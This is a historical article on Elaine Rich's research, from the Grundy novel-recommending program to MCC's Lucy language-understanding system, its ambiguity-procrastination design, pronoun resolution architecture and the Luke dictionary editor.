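# Elaine Rich and natural language research at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC)

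## From the University of Texas to MCC, 1979 to 1985

Elaine Rich is an American computer scientist who wrote one of the best-known textbooks on artificial intelligence and did early research on programs that adapt to the person using them. In 1985 she left the faculty of the University of Texas at Austin for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a local research consortium funded by its shareholder companies. Her group there spent the following years on programs that understand typed English. It built one called Lucy, then an editor for Lucy's dictionary called Luke, and in 1990 it described a larger system called KBNL.

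People wrote the grammar, the dictionary and the facts about the world for these programs by hand, whereas later programs learn language from large bodies of text. Throughout their work, the MCC researchers dealt with the question of how much of this labour a language program needs and how to limit it. The question had already come up, in a small way, in Rich's doctoral thesis.

### Grundy, the program that recommended novels

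Rich studied linguistics and applied mathematics at Brown University, graduated in 1972, and received a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon in 1979. The thesis, *Building and Exploiting User Models*, covers what a program needs to know about its user and how it can find out without a long questionnaire. The test case was Grundy, a program that recommended novels, as a librarian might.

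*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes how Grundy, like a librarian meeting a stranger, used a few clues about a user and assumed the rest until something contradicted it. Rich defined a stereotype as a set of guesses about a kind of person. Each guess has an attribute, a value (often on a scale from −5 to 5) and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The stereotype for a sports fan, for instance, put the taste for thrills at 5 with a rating of 700, and the taste for romance at −5 with a rating of 500. Certain events, which Rich called triggers, activated a stereotype. Grundy then merged the guesses of all the active stereotypes into one model of the user and recorded the source of each entry. When numeric values conflicted, the program averaged them, weighted by their ratings, and lowered its confidence. For one woman who had described herself as a feminist and an intellectual,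 three stereotypes gave conflicting values for piety, which Grundy combined into −3 with a rating of only 423.

In a dialogue in the paper, a new user types the name John Greene. Grundy activates a stereotype for people in general, whose guesses are weak and middling, and, because of the name "John", another for men. It then asks him to describe himself in a few words. It has no entries for "unconventional", "open" and "direct", but it does for "humorous", "jewish" and "eccentric", among others. From "jewish" it infers liberal politics and an interest in religion. It suggests *Earth Angels*, a book about a girl from Catholic schools who almost takes her final vows as a nun, but the book does not appeal to Greene.

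Grundy then uses its notes about where each guess came from to go back through its reasons for the choice. It asks about them one at a time, in an order that favours the least certain: the depth of the characters, the amount of romance, the politics, the relationship of man to God. The last guess proves wrong, so Grundy corrects that entry and asks nothing more, since it was designed to ask as few questions as possible. Its next suggestion is a book Greene has already read and liked, and he accepts the one after that, *The Crying of Lot 49*.

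Grundy also revised the stereotypes themselves. When new information about a user bore on a stereotype's prediction, the program moved the predicted value a little way towards it:

new value = (old value × *c* + observed value) / (*c* + 1)

The constant *c* had to be large so that a few unusual users could not change a stereotype much. When a prediction was confirmed, its rating also rose by the rating of the new information divided by the old rating. Information rated 800 would raise a rating of 100 to 108, but a rating of 500 only to 501.6. A contradicted prediction's rating fell by the same amount. Over the trials, the stereotype for men drifted away from fast plots and suspense, which Rich attributed to the men in the trials being mostly intellectuals.

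Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They said they might like 102 of the 141 books it chose with the user model (72 percent), compared with 54 of the 114 it picked at random (47 percent). The gap is an imperfect measure of how well Grundy chose books, because people were judging short descriptions rather than novels they had read. For the random books, Grundy also picked at random which features to describe, so some of the advantage may have come from better descriptions. Rich judged that Grundy did "a respectable job".

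On her university home page, Rich later contrasted Grundy with collaborative filtering, the now common method by which a shop recommends what similar customers bought. Collaborative filtering draws on a huge number of purchases but has no information about why customers liked what they bought. Grundy's recommendations were based on reasons a reader might like a book, but this was possible only because somebody had written a description of every book by hand.

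### Six years at Texas

Rich joined the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin in 1979. Her textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, came out in 1983 and was translated into Japanese, French, Spanish, German, Italian and Portuguese. According to a biography on the bookselling site InformIT, at least a decade of the world's computer scientists learned the subject from it. This is a bookseller's praise, but the book certainly sold well. InformIT reports sales of more than 250,000 copies for the first two editions, while Rich's home page gives the same figure for three.

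The biography also lists the grants of those years. Rich's own line of research received a small one, $56,000 from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1980, with Rich as principal investigator, to continue the work on user models. She shared the larger grants with colleagues. In 1982 she and four others received $3.7 million from the NSF for an experimental computing facility, and in 1984 she and three others received $1.3 million from the Army Research Office for an artificial intelligence laboratory. InformIT singles out the 1982 grant because it gave the department its first serious money for the machines and networks that research groups need to build large software together.

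That research was moving towards language. Grundy's users could describe themselves only in single words, a limit that Rich blamed on the program and not on the idea of a user model. In *Users are individuals*, written at Texas, Rich (1983) used a conversation at an airline counter to show why a program that converses needs such a model. A customer asks the price of a ticket to New York and then asks when the next plane is. The clerk answers that the next plane is full but that there is room on one leaving at 8:04. The literal answer, 6:53, would have been useless. The clerk could give a better one because the first question had shown that the customer wanted to get to New York. If the same customer came the next day to meet somebody arriving from there, the question about the next plane would call for a different reply.

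A program could parse the customer's question perfectly and still give a bad answer, because a good answer depends partly on things the question doesn't state, such as the customer's goals. These goals also change from one conversation to the next, so a program has to infer them quickly and detect when they no longer apply. Grundy never faced that problem because its models held slow-changing facts, such as a reader's tolerance for violence in novels, which it could refine over many sessions.

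The same paper described a help program being built for Scribe, a document formatting system. Users would ask it questions such as "Why are the margins so wide?" The program stored its knowledge of Scribe as rules, each with a condition and an effect. In a simple rule, the condition was a single Scribe command and the effect was what that command did. But most commands behaved differently depending on Scribe's internal settings, so one command often needed several rules. Many of the effects were themselves commands, which other rules described. Even for one piece of software, putting an expert's knowledge into a form a program could use took a fair amount of work, and the help program also had to handle questions in English.

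Rich had also published directly on language interfaces before the MCC project. Rich (1984), *Natural-Language Interfaces*, is a nine-page article in the magazine *Computer*, and a computer science bibliography, dblp's *Elaine Rich*, lists a 1985 conference paper titled "Natural Language Understanding: How Natural Can It be?"

### A consortium with shareholders

A group of American computer and semiconductor manufacturers founded MCC in late 1982. They were responding to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to produce a new kind of computer by 1991, which many Western companies saw as an attempt to capture the high end of the market. The consortium's first head was Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency. Its member companies paid for the research, and it took no government money for many years. In 1983, Austin won the competition to house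 MCC, partly because the University of Texas offered land.

MCC's programme in advanced computer architecture had four parts: artificial intelligence, human interfaces, databases and parallel processing. Rich joined the Human Interface Laboratory, which worked on how people and programs communicate, including through typed English. dblp lists a one-page notice from 1988 by James Hollan, James Miller, Rich and Wayne Wilner, and its title, "Knowledge Bases and Tools for Building Integrated Multimedia Intelligent Interfaces", summarises the laboratory's purpose. In the spring of 1985, MCC's artificial intelligence programme already had a language project, which dealt partly with adapting a system from one human language to another.

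Neither of the two accounts of Rich's career explains why she moved. InformIT gives the year and the posts, while Rich's home page covers Grundy and the textbooks at length but does not mention MCC.

Rich began as a member of the technical staff, became associate director of the Human Interface Laboratory, and in 1988 became director of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to InformIT, she set research agendas, helped transfer technology from MCC to its shareholder companies, and managed laboratory budgets of between $1 million and $3 million a year. She also had to win and keep the shareholders' support for her laboratory's projects. Even the low end of that budget range is about eighteen times the 1980 grant for user models, though the grant went to one professor and the budgets paid a whole laboratory's staff. The source of the money probably mattered as much as the amount,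 since companies that pay for research year after year can reasonably ask what they will be able to use.

### English and the knowledge base

A natural language interface is a program that lets people use another program by typing ordinary English. Several were on sale by 1985. The best established, Intellect, had its first commercial installation in 1981 and was installed at about 70 sites a year until mid-1984, when the rate doubled. These products mostly answered questions from conventional databases, which are essentially tables of records. If a user asks which employees in Dallas earn more than $40,000, the interface has to find the right columns and compare values.

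Rich's group wanted to build an English interface for a different kind of program, one that works from a knowledge base. A knowledge base is a store of facts in a formal language, with its objects sorted into classes and subclasses, from which a program can draw conclusions. If it contains the facts that every laser printer is a printer and that every printer needs paper, a program can conclude that a laser printer needs paper, though nobody entered that fact. To be useful in this way, a knowledge base has to separate things that people treat as the same when they talk, which makes English hard to translate into its formal language.

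*Ambiguity Procrastination* (1987), by Rich, Wittenburg, Jim Barnett and David Wroblewski, gives the word "mean" as an example. Lucy's first application was a help system for a statistics program. Its knowledge base had separate concepts for the mean as a mathematical notion and for the function that calculates it, but English uses the same word for both. Dividing a subject into finer concepts makes the program more knowledgeable, but it also makes translation harder because each English word may stand for more of them.

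Combinations of words are even harder to interpret. Olive oil, corn oil and peanut oil are all pressed from the thing named, but baby oil is meant for babies. No general rule gives the right relation between the two nouns, so the builders had to store that information with the individual concepts. Prepositions cause a similar difficulty. "For" can express many relations, depending on the things it connects. The interface must also choose a relation that the knowledge base actually contains, not just a sensible one, and the knowledge base's designers may not have had English sentences in mind.

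Building an interface for a single program and fitting every word to it would avoid much of this, but the MCC group set itself a more general task. Rich and Wittenburg state the goal as "a portable English front end subsystem for knowledge-based, interactive computer systems". By "portable" they mean that the builders could move the interface from one application to another without starting again. This would have suited a consortium whose members sold different products, since each could in principle have attached the same interface to its own software. The grammar of English would stay the same, but somebody would have to write new links between English words and the terms of the knowledge base for each application.

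## Lucy: putting off ambiguous readings, 1986 to 1988

Rich's group at MCC, known as Lingo, developed Lucy. The group designed most of the program around the problem that a grammar covering a reasonable amount of English finds many more structures in a sentence than a reader notices.

### How analyses multiply

Martin, Church and Patil (1981) counted these structures at MIT in *Preliminary Analysis of a Breadth-First Parsing Algorithm*. They ran a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, on questions and requests from managers. The managers thought they were typing to a computer, but a researcher in another room was writing the answers. The median sentence had four analyses, but a few sentences had so many that the average was 22.5. The highest count was 958, for a request for product costs that began "In as much as allocating costs is a tough job".

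Phrases that can attach in more than one place account for much of this growth. The MIT group tested the parser on artificial sentences such as "It was the number of products of products", adding another "of products" each time. Two of these phrases gave 2 analyses, four gave 14 and eight gave 1,430. The counts follow a series called the Catalan numbers, in which *n* phrases have

(2*n*)! / (*n*! × (*n* + 1)!)

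analyses. Martin and colleagues wanted their parser to find every analysis so that the program could ask the user which one was right. This would have helped a commercial interface called ROBOT, which could confuse the word "me" with the abbreviation for Maine in a request for sales figures. It would not help with a sentence that has 958 analyses.

Lucy, like most language programs of its time, worked in a fixed order. A parser handled grammar, then a semantic stage handled meaning, and a last stage related the sentence to the conversation. In *Canonical Representation in NLP System Design* (February 1988), Wittenburg and Barnett show why the number of analyses is a problem for this design. If a sentence has three independent ambiguities, two with three readings each and one with two, the parser finds 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses. It passes them all to the semantic stage, which may reject 17 as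 nonsense. The parser can't reject them itself because it uses only grammar.

### Ambiguity procrastination

The group called its answer ambiguity procrastination, meaning that a program should not choose between readings, or even list them, until it has the knowledge to decide. The group wanted to reduce search, since a program does not have to follow up readings it never lists. It also wanted to avoid assertions that the program might later have to withdraw. A program that guesses has to keep track of everything that depends on the guess in case it is wrong, which a program that only adds facts does not need to do. Rich and colleagues argued that if a problem is consistent at the start and a contradiction turns up later, some part of the program must have committed itself too early.

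To follow this rule, the parser passed on a canonical representation in place of the 18 analyses. This was a single structure that stood for a family of possible analyses. The semantic stage would unpack it later, when it had the facts to reject the wrong readings. Several researchers had already proposed such representations for particular kinds of ambiguity. Lucy used them for five kinds: the senses of words, idioms, the grouping of nouns, the attachment of phrases, and the scope of words like "every".

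Wittenburg and Barnett acknowledge that the method saves nothing in the worst case. If the semantic stage can't reject the wrong readings either, all 18 analyses reappear there.

### "I compute the mean price data"

The 1987 paper shows how Lucy processes three sentences from its first application, the help system for a statistics program called VSTAT. The first is "I compute the mean price data".

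The parser identifies "compute" as the verb, "I" as its subject and "the mean price data" as its object. It doesn't decide whether "mean price" describes the data or "mean" describes the price data. It gives every such compound the same structure, in which each word modifies everything to its right, and the later stages can then try any grouping. The grammar can't produce a different structure because it has to convert a noun into an adjective before the noun can modify another noun, and it converts only single words, so "mean price" never forms a unit.

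Lucy then rewrites the parse as the initial logical form, a list of assertions whose predicates are still English words. Every person, thing and event in the sentence gets a label. One assertion is that there is an event of computing, with the speaker as subject and the compound as object. Another is that the compound consists of "mean", "price" and "data". The whole compound is the object because the last noun in a compound doesn't always name what the compound refers to. Wittenburg and Barnett's example is a stone lion, which is a stone and not a lion. Similarly, "mean price data" will turn out to refer to a mean.

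The second translation produces the final logical form, in which terms of the knowledge base replace the English words. Lucy takes the assertions one at a time and looks up each word's semantic mapping, a rule that translates the word into those terms. The rule for "compute" adds five constraints:

- The event is a computational process.
- The process has an agent.
- The agent is a person.
- The process has an output.
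- The output is something that can be computed.

"Mean" has two mappings, one for the mathematical notion and one for the VSTAT function. In this knowledge base, only the mathematical notion can be computed. Once Lucy applies the constraints from "compute", it can rule out the function and select the right sense of "mean" without guessing.

Lucy then works out the compound. Starting from the right, it looks up each noun, along with anything the knowledge base's builders recorded about how that concept combines with others. In the final logical form, the current user is the agent of a computation whose output is a mean, and the input to the mean is a data set named "price". The sentence never mentions inputs, outputs or names, so Lucy gets these relations from the knowledge base and the mappings. The last stage can then use the description to search the current context for the mean the user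 is talking about.

### Idioms, attached phrases and quantifiers

The second sentence is "The system looks up the word for the user". "Look up" can be a two-word verb meaning to search for something in a dictionary, or "look" can be a verb on its own, with "up the word" giving the direction, as in "look up the chimney". "For the user" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the action or the word.

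The parser treats "up the word" as a direction unless the word order rules this out, as it does in "look the word up". This analysis still allows an idiomatic reading. While building the initial logical form, Lucy checks a dictionary of idioms, finds "look up", and writes out two alternatives, a dictionary search and plain looking. Rich and colleagues concede that this partly violates their own principle, since Lucy does not yet have the information to choose between them.

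The exception arises because the two motives for procrastination conflict here. In Lucy, each assertion adds constraints to the final logical form and never changes those that another assertion has added. Idioms don't work that way, because "kick the bucket" refers to neither kicking nor a bucket. If Lucy translated the separate words first and identified the idiom later, it would have to withdraw the translations. Wittenburg and Barnett point out that idioms can also change how many things a sentence is about. For example, "it" in a later sentence can refer to a real bucket, but not to the one in the idiom. The group therefore accepted an early branch to avoid withdrawing assertions later.

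Lucy can leave "for the user" undecided for longer. The initial logical form lists the places where the phrase could attach and leaves a blank for whatever "for" connects to the user. Lucy fills the blank after translating the nouns and verbs. Wittenburg and Barnett illustrate this with "I saw the boy on Monday". One mapping lets "on" express a time if it connects an event to a day. Seeing is an event and a boy is not, so "on Monday" must modify "saw". This order is based on the assumption that nouns and verbs are more useful for interpreting a preposition than the reverse.

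The third sentence, "Every command computes a function", could mean that each command computes its own function or that they all compute the same one. To express the first reading, Lucy adds an assertion that the function depends on the command. Without that assertion, the question is still open. In the example, Lucy chooses the first reading by default, because it tested readings only against the knowledge base's system of classes, which doesn't settle questions about "every".

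Later researchers also found it useful to leave such questions open. *Robust Grammatical Analysis for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (1999) describes OVIS, a system that could translate a sentence into the terms of its application without first listing the possible scopes of its quantifiers.

### When the branches came back

Lucy's parser handled several kinds of ambiguity without listing the possible readings. But the 1987 paper acknowledges that branching often occurred later, in the semantic stage, and anticipates that readers will ask what had been gained.

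Part of their reply was a plan for Lucy to start with vaguer translations, which the program they described did not do. Instead of listing two exact senses of "mean", its mapping could state only that some kind of averaging is involved, and the verb "compute" would supply the rest. The verb has to settle the meaning anyway, so nothing is lost by waiting for it. The paper concludes that total branching might fall if the parser could return one analysis per sentence and the group could find the right constraints for the later stages. The group was also looking into the opposite approach, in which the parser could detect ambiguity but would be just one more source of constraints, working in the same space as the rest.

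According to a footnote in the paper, several ambiguities interact in sentences like the one with "look up". The group had kept the grammar down to one analysis only by straining the relation between a sentence's structure and its meaning. The group promised to discuss later whether this was worthwhile, and Wittenburg and Barnett did so in their 1988 paper.

### What a single analysis cost

Rich and her colleagues judged that putting off ambiguous readings had generally reduced the amount of searching in Lucy. The parser usually returned one analysis, and the semantic stage usually ruled out most of the readings once it unpacked them. The grammar was also easier to debug, because a person can check one or two analyses of a sentence but not hundreds.

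Keeping to a single analysis had made the grammar itself worse, though. "John looked up the mountain" can mean that he gazed towards the top or that he found it in a reference book, and the group wanted one analysis to cover both. They chose the one in which "up the mountain" is a direction. But the grammar also had to handle "John looked it up", where this analysis is impossible, without allowing a second analysis of the mountain sentence. So the group listed "look" as a transitive verb, one that takes a direct object, although only "look up" is transitive. For "John caught up", they had to list "catch" as a verb that needs no object. They also had to exclude particles such as "up" from the position between a verb and its object, where English speakers often put them. Wittenburg and Barnett concluded that the need to eliminate alternative analyses was now determining the grammar's design,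 at the expense of linguistic principle.

Even noun compounds, the easiest case, could be a problem when joined by "and". "Tea and ginger cake" can mean one cake with two flavours, which takes "is", or a drink and a cake, which take "are". The parser therefore needed the structure inside the phrase, which the canonical representation did not specify.

The step from the parse to the initial logical form also became more complicated. In "John is next to Mary", for example, the grammar attached "next to Mary" to the fragment "John is", so a special routine had to detach the phrase and move it. The group wrote this step as a procedure because its many conditional changes would have been hard to state as rules.

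Later, the semantic stage had to do grammatical work that the parser had put off. In "I saw a man on the hill with a telescope", if "on the hill" describes the seeing, "with a telescope" cannot describe the man. The program can tell this only from the structure of the sentence, so the semantic stage had to keep track of structure. It also needed the original English verbs, even though the final logical form was meant to get away from English words. "Send" marks the recipient with "to", as in "I sent a letter to Mary", while "buy" marks it with "for". If the program no longer has the word "send", it may take "I sent it for John" to mean that John received the thing.

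In one case, late attachment seemed impossible. Lucy checked that verbs and their objects made sense together before it attached prepositional phrases. The object of "drink" has to be a liquid, and a bottle is a piece of glass, so "drink a bottle of beer" failed the check before "of beer" was attached. The group could have given "bottle" a second meaning, a quantity of liquid, but this would have made "I found a bottle on the beach" needlessly ambiguous. It also would not have been enough, because almost any object can serve as a container. Wittenburg and Barnett give the example of "a hubcap of beer". They thought it best to treat "of" separately and attach it earlier, even though this added more complication.

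These distortions mattered because Lucy was meant to be portable. Anyone moving it to a new application would have to enter new words under categories that made little linguistic sense. Wittenburg and Barnett also doubted that the grammar could be used in a program that generates English or one that handles several languages.

Lucy's parser was easier to reuse than its grammar. In *Application-Specific Issues in Natural Language Interfacer Development for a Diagnostic Expert System*, Ryan, Root and Olawsky describe an English interface that they built at Honeywell for Page-X, a program that diagnosed printer faults. Technicians could type descriptions such as "white line going down page". The interface used Lucy's parser with a grammar from an earlier Honeywell project. For ambiguous words, Ryan and colleagues wrote several translation rules, each with the context in which it applied, and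 a default for when no context fitted. Their project is therefore evidence that the parser could be reused in another application, but it doesn't provide evidence that procrastination could be.

### The verdict and its use

After two years of work on the method, Wittenburg and Barnett concluded that it offered "no real alternative" to more complex designs, in which grammar, meaning and context interact throughout. The group had liked the fixed order of stages because each stage was independent, but the stages were no longer independent once the semantic stage needed information from the parser.

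They cautioned that one case history does not necessarily justify general conclusions, and that the group might have applied the design badly. In particular, Lingo had built the canonical representations into the grammar by hand. A program could instead start from a linguistically sound grammar and derive the shared structures automatically. They associated this approach with Church and Patil's *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982) and hoped to try it in a redesign of Lucy. They also thought that canonical representations might still suit a limited program, for noun compounds or attaching phrases.

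The two MCC papers give stronger evidence for the method's drawbacks than for its benefits. Any English speaker can check the examples of what went wrong, but readers have to trust the builders that the method reduced search. Neither paper reports accuracy on a test set or gives figures for search with and without the method. Martin and colleagues had proposed in 1981 that researchers first count the analyses a parser produces without any such technique, then measure how far the technique reduces that number. For Lucy, this would probably have required a second grammar, because the group had written the method into the first.

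Other researchers soon cited the finding without the caveat. In *Integrating Natural Language Processing and Knowledge Based Processing*, a 1990 paper from the computer company Unisys, Passonneau, Weir and colleagues used Lucy as evidence that canonical structures undermine the separation between a program's parts. Carl Weir had been a member of Lingo. Their program, KERNEL, read short naval messages, including one about an aircraft that "splashed" (shot down) a hostile bomber "proceeding inbound" to a carrier. The grammar does not settle when the bomber was approaching, so a program has to use the structure of the sentence and knowledge of the situation at the same time to work it out.

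Passonneau and colleagues proposed that all the parts of a program should post facts in a common language to a shared store, known as a blackboard. They had not fully built this design. It would abandon Lucy's fixed order of stages but keep the idea of procrastination, since one of their six principles was that a program should be able to postpone a decision when it lacks the information to make it. They named two existing programs that already worked partly this way, including Lucy, in the component that worked out what pronouns refer to.

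## Pronouns and the dictionary editor Luke, 1988

Lucy identified what pronouns referred to only after translating the rest of a sentence. For "Dave created a file. He printed it", the translation contained an event of creating, with Dave as the agent and a file as the object, and an event of printing whose agent and object were still unknown. The pronoun component then had to identify "he" as Dave and "it" as the file.

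Linguists had no complete theory of how people do this, but they had many partial ones. Some were simple rules of grammar, such as that "he" can't refer to several people. Others dealt with which topic a conversation is centred on at a given moment. In February 1988, Rich and LuperFoy's *An Architecture for Anaphora Resolution* described how Lucy combined them. (Anaphora is the use of words, such as pronouns, whose meaning depends on something else in the text.) Rich and LuperFoy reasoned that a complete theory would have been worth programming directly, and that with no theory at all they would have had to improvise. Because they had partial theories, they turned each one into a separate module, called a constraint source. The modules proposed candidates and scored one another's proposals.

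Jerry Hobbs's 1978 method had built one strategy into the program's control structure. Lucy's design was not tied to any theory, so builders could add a new theory or run two rival versions side by side to compare them. TEAM, an English interface that Barbara Grosz and colleagues described in 1987, already used a similar arrangement to determine the scope of words like "every".

### Four functions and a handler

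Each constraint source had four functions, though a simple source could leave some of them empty:

- The modeller kept any record of the conversation that the source needed beyond the one all sources shared.
- The constraint poster added restrictions that linked several pronouns in one sentence. For "He saw him", it could state that the two words refer to different people before Lucy looked for either of them.
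- The proposer returned a list of candidates for a pronoun, each with a starting score.
- The evaluator scored candidates that other sources had proposed.

For each new sentence, Lucy ran all the modellers and constraint posters, then processed the pronouns one at a time. A module called the handler went through the sources in order and collected their proposals. It passed each new candidate to the other sources' evaluators and updated the candidate's running score after each evaluation. If the score fell to the minimum, which was −2.5 at the time, the handler stopped evaluating that candidate.

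The order of the sources affected the speed. Recency came first because it proposed so many candidates that the right one was almost always among them. The checks on number, gender and animacy came next because they ran quickly and eliminated most candidates before the slower sources ran.

Lucy accepted the best candidate only if its score exceeded the next best by more than 0.5. Otherwise it could use ambiguity procrastination again, leaving the pronoun unresolved in case a later sentence clarified it, or it could ask the user, since Lucy was meant for conversation. Rich and LuperFoy noted that a program reading a text would have nobody to ask, so it might have to guess and be ready to backtrack.

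### Scores and confidence

In the first version, every source scored every candidate from −5 to 5, and the handler took the plain average. A source with no relevant information still had to give a score, which affected the average. For example, if one source scored a candidate at 4 and three uninformed sources scored it at 0, the average fell to 1. A source also could not indicate how reliable its score was. The group could tune the system to work fairly well, but had to retune everything whenever it added a source or changed one slightly.

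The second version therefore paired each score with a confidence between 0 and 1:

running score = sum of (score × confidence) / sum of confidences

A source with nothing to contribute now gave a confidence of 0, which left the running score unchanged. Rich's program Grundy, which recommended novels, had combined conflicting stereotypes in much the same way, using an average weighted by confidence ratings.

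Rich and LuperFoy show the calculation for "Jon created a file for himself. He sent it to Carl and Dave." To resolve "it", recency proposed eight candidates. One was the referent of "himself", with a score of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. It passed three evaluators, but then failed the animacy check, because "it" can't refer to a person. A failed check counted as −5 with a confidence of 0.9, so the running score became

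(1 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.9) = −2.857

This was below the minimum, so the handler dropped the candidate. The file also started at 1 and stayed there because no evaluator objected to it. The event of creating failed at once because nobody can send an event.

The best rejected candidate finished at −2.5, which made the gap 3.5. A note beside the printed trace lists it as 4.5, but both figures are far above the required 0.5. The paper's table of recency scores also doesn't quite match the trace. The table lists 1 for candidates from the current sentence and 2 for those from the previous sentence, but the trace fits the opposite order.

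### Built and planned sources

Eight constraint sources were working in Lucy by 1988:

| Source | What it did |
|---|---|
| Recency | Proposed things from the current sentence and the two before it |
| Number agreement | Rejected plural candidates for singular pronouns, and the reverse |
| Gender agreement | Rejected candidates of the wrong gender |
| Animacy | Rejected living things for "it" and lifeless things for "he" or "she" |
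| Disjoint reference | Proposed John for "himself" in "John saw himself", but rejected John for "him" in "John saw him" |
| Semantic type consistency | Rejected candidates whose class in the knowledge base did not fit the sentence |
| Global focus | Proposed, for "it", the program to which Lucy was attached |
| Cataphora | Proposed a name that comes after the pronoun, as in "When he is happy, John sings" |

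Semantic type consistency relied most on the knowledge base. In "The system created an error log. It printed it", both pronouns are "it", so grammar can't determine which refers to the system and which to the log. But if only people and computers can print, the first "it" can't be the log, and if only information can be printed, the second can't be the system.

Six more sources were planned but not built. Semantic content consistency would reason from wider knowledge instead of just checking classes. Local focus would track the current topic, and rhetorical structure would treat a conversation as a set of plans for reaching the speakers' goals. Logical accessibility would prevent "it" from referring to a donkey in "If a farmer doesn't own a donkey, he beats it", when no particular donkey is meant. Set generation would form the pair that "they" refers to in "Mary picked up Sue. They went to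 the movies", and generic "they" would handle complaints such as "Why don't they ever fix the roads?"

The working sources therefore covered mostly grammar and classes. Rich and LuperFoy acknowledge that the required margin of 0.5 hardly mattered yet, because these sources either rejected a candidate outright or gave only a very weak preference. Their one example of a source with finely graded preferences is semantic content consistency, which they had not built. If Jon had created a file and a report, both would presumably have passed every check and tied at 1.0, and Lucy would have had to wait or ask. The confidence ratings solved the problem of uninformed sources, but the group had not yet tested whether the formula could weigh several real preferences.

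### What later programs kept

The design outlasted Lucy at MCC. LuperFoy's 1992 paper *The Representation of Multimodal User Interface Dialogues Using Discourse Pegs* credits it in describing the Human Interface Tool Suite (HITS), a set of tools from Rich's old laboratory that let people combine typed English with mouse clicks. Its builders applied HITS to three interfaces, including an editor for Cyc, MCC's store of common-sense knowledge, and a tool for designing photocopier display panels. When a user typed "EDIT it" and the program could not identify the referent, it replied that the meaning of "it" was unclear and asked the user to click on one of two objects. Rich and LuperFoy had described this option of asking the user in their 1988 work.

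In *Shared Preferences* (1991), two other MCC researchers, Barnett and Mani, tried to use the method to generate English. They sorted the sources into proposers, filters and rankers, and suggested that a program should use a pronoun only if the same procedure would lead a reader to the right referent. They planned to build this into KBNL, Lucy's successor, but admitted that it was a poor guide to when a pronoun is a good choice. In practice, they conceded, it meant little more than guessing and then running the understanding program to check the guess.

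Outside MCC, Aone and McKee used a similar division into generators, filters and orderers for English, Spanish and Japanese in *A Language-Independent Anaphora Resolution System for Understanding Multilingual Texts* (1993). They did not adopt the combined score, and wrote that setting and adding up the scores needed more research with more data. When several candidates passed the filters, their program used only the orderer that had worked best for that type of expression on texts in which people had marked the right answers.

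Rich and LuperFoy had recommended their design as a way to compare theories by experiment, but they published no such comparison and no accuracy figures. Popescu-Belis and Robba later remarked on the missing evaluation in *Cooperation between Pronoun and Reference Resolution for Unrestricted Texts*. A test system at the University of Rochester came closer to the original aim. In *A Flexible Architecture for Reference Resolution* (1999), Byron and Tetreault liken its modules to Lucy's, except that Lucy's were not designed to be easily switched on and off. The Rochester system used a genetic algorithm, which improves a solution by repeated variation and selection, to find combinations of modules that resolved the most pronouns correctly. This required texts with the correct answers already marked, and the MCC papers do not mention any such texts.

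### Fitting Lucy to a finished knowledge base

Lucy could reject an error log as the thing doing the printing only because somebody had written a semantic mapping for "print" that required a person or a computer in that role. In *Luke*, also from February 1988, Wroblewski and Rich describe how the group wrote these mappings for Lucy's first application, the statistics help system.

The knowledge base for the help system was mostly complete when the language group began. For each word, the group asked the designers which part of the knowledge base it should map onto. This was long and tedious. The knowledge base was large and several people had built it, so the designer being interviewed often did not know the relevant part well. That designer might name one class that fitted a word but not know whether it was the only one.

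The interviews also exposed inconsistencies in the knowledge base. The group could repair them or accept them, but accepting them usually made a word ambiguous for no good reason. Sometimes no mapping was possible. A user might type "the mouse", meaning the mouse icon on the screen, when the knowledge base had no concept for that icon. Adding the missing concept solved the immediate problem. Sometimes redesigning part of the knowledge base would have been better, but by then this was usually too much work.

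The group also couldn't write the mappings just once, because any sizeable knowledge base keeps changing for a long time. Mappings would be easiest to write for a complete knowledge base, but the group could avoid the worst problems only by starting while the designers could still change the knowledge base.

Wroblewski and Rich don't say how many mappings the group wrote or how long the work took, and their account also helps justify their new tool. But the difficulties they describe are specific, and they matter for portability because writing new mappings required the time and memory of the people who had built the application.

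### Building both together

The group's answer was to develop the application and its English interface at the same time, around one shared knowledge base. Wroblewski and Rich called this the dual-application model. Designers who considered only one of the two when choosing concepts would make the other worse. Luke, the tool for this approach, combined an ordinary knowledge base editor, which could run without any language features, with an extension that kept the dictionary of semantic mappings consistent with the knowledge base.

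Suppose a developer creates a class called *canine*. Luke starts a short interview to find out which words refer to it, and the developer enters the noun "dog". Luke records this as an association, which consists of a word, its part of speech and a structure in the knowledge base:

<"dog", noun, *canine*>

Heuristics then turn the association into a semantic mapping, under which anything described as a dog in a sentence belongs to the class *canine*. Luke displays the mapping for the developer to check and correct before it enters the dictionary. This step was based on the view that people are better at checking a proposed structure than at writing a correct one from scratch.

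The heuristics could infer more from verbs. A mapping for "make" might describe a creating event with an agent and an object, and specify that the object is a graphic object. Luke could use a verb's mapping to suggest mappings for related nouns, such as "computation" from "compute". It could also use the verb's requirements for its subject and object to work out what prepositions after the noun should mean.

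In an early version, Luke built the mappings later, in the background, without showing them to anyone. Lucy often interpreted the sentences correctly anyway, so users came to believe that the associations they had entered were the reason. When a mapping turned out to be wrong, they did not know where it had come from or how to fix it. The group then moved the check to the end of the interview.

### Keeping the dictionary correct

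Earlier tools had offered little support for maintaining existing mappings. Wroblewski and Rich thought maintenance might prove more important than collecting the mappings. If a developer deletes a class, every mapping that refers to it becomes invalid. Adding classes can also make old mappings too vague, as when "poodle" and "doberman" both map to *canine* and a developer then adds a class for each breed.

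After each change to the classes or relations, Luke found the mappings that the change might affect and added tasks to verify them to an agenda. Developers could do these tasks at once, put them off, or pass them to a colleague with a note. One screen in the paper shows Jim Barnett referring a mapping for the preposition "for" to Wroblewski in November 1987. Luke's users were knowledge engineers, who needed some understanding of how Lucy analysed meaning but could leave the harder linguistic questions to a specialist.

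Luke did not do the same for new rules of inference, because it could not determine what a new rule implied for the meanings of words without detailed knowledge of the application. Even for classes, Luke could only find the mappings that might be wrong, and a person had to decide whether they were.

### English as a tool for the builders

These interviews and checks made building a knowledge base slower. Wroblewski and Rich argued that a team that wanted an English interface would have to do this work sooner or later, and that doing it late could be very expensive. They also wanted the work to bring developers some immediate benefit.

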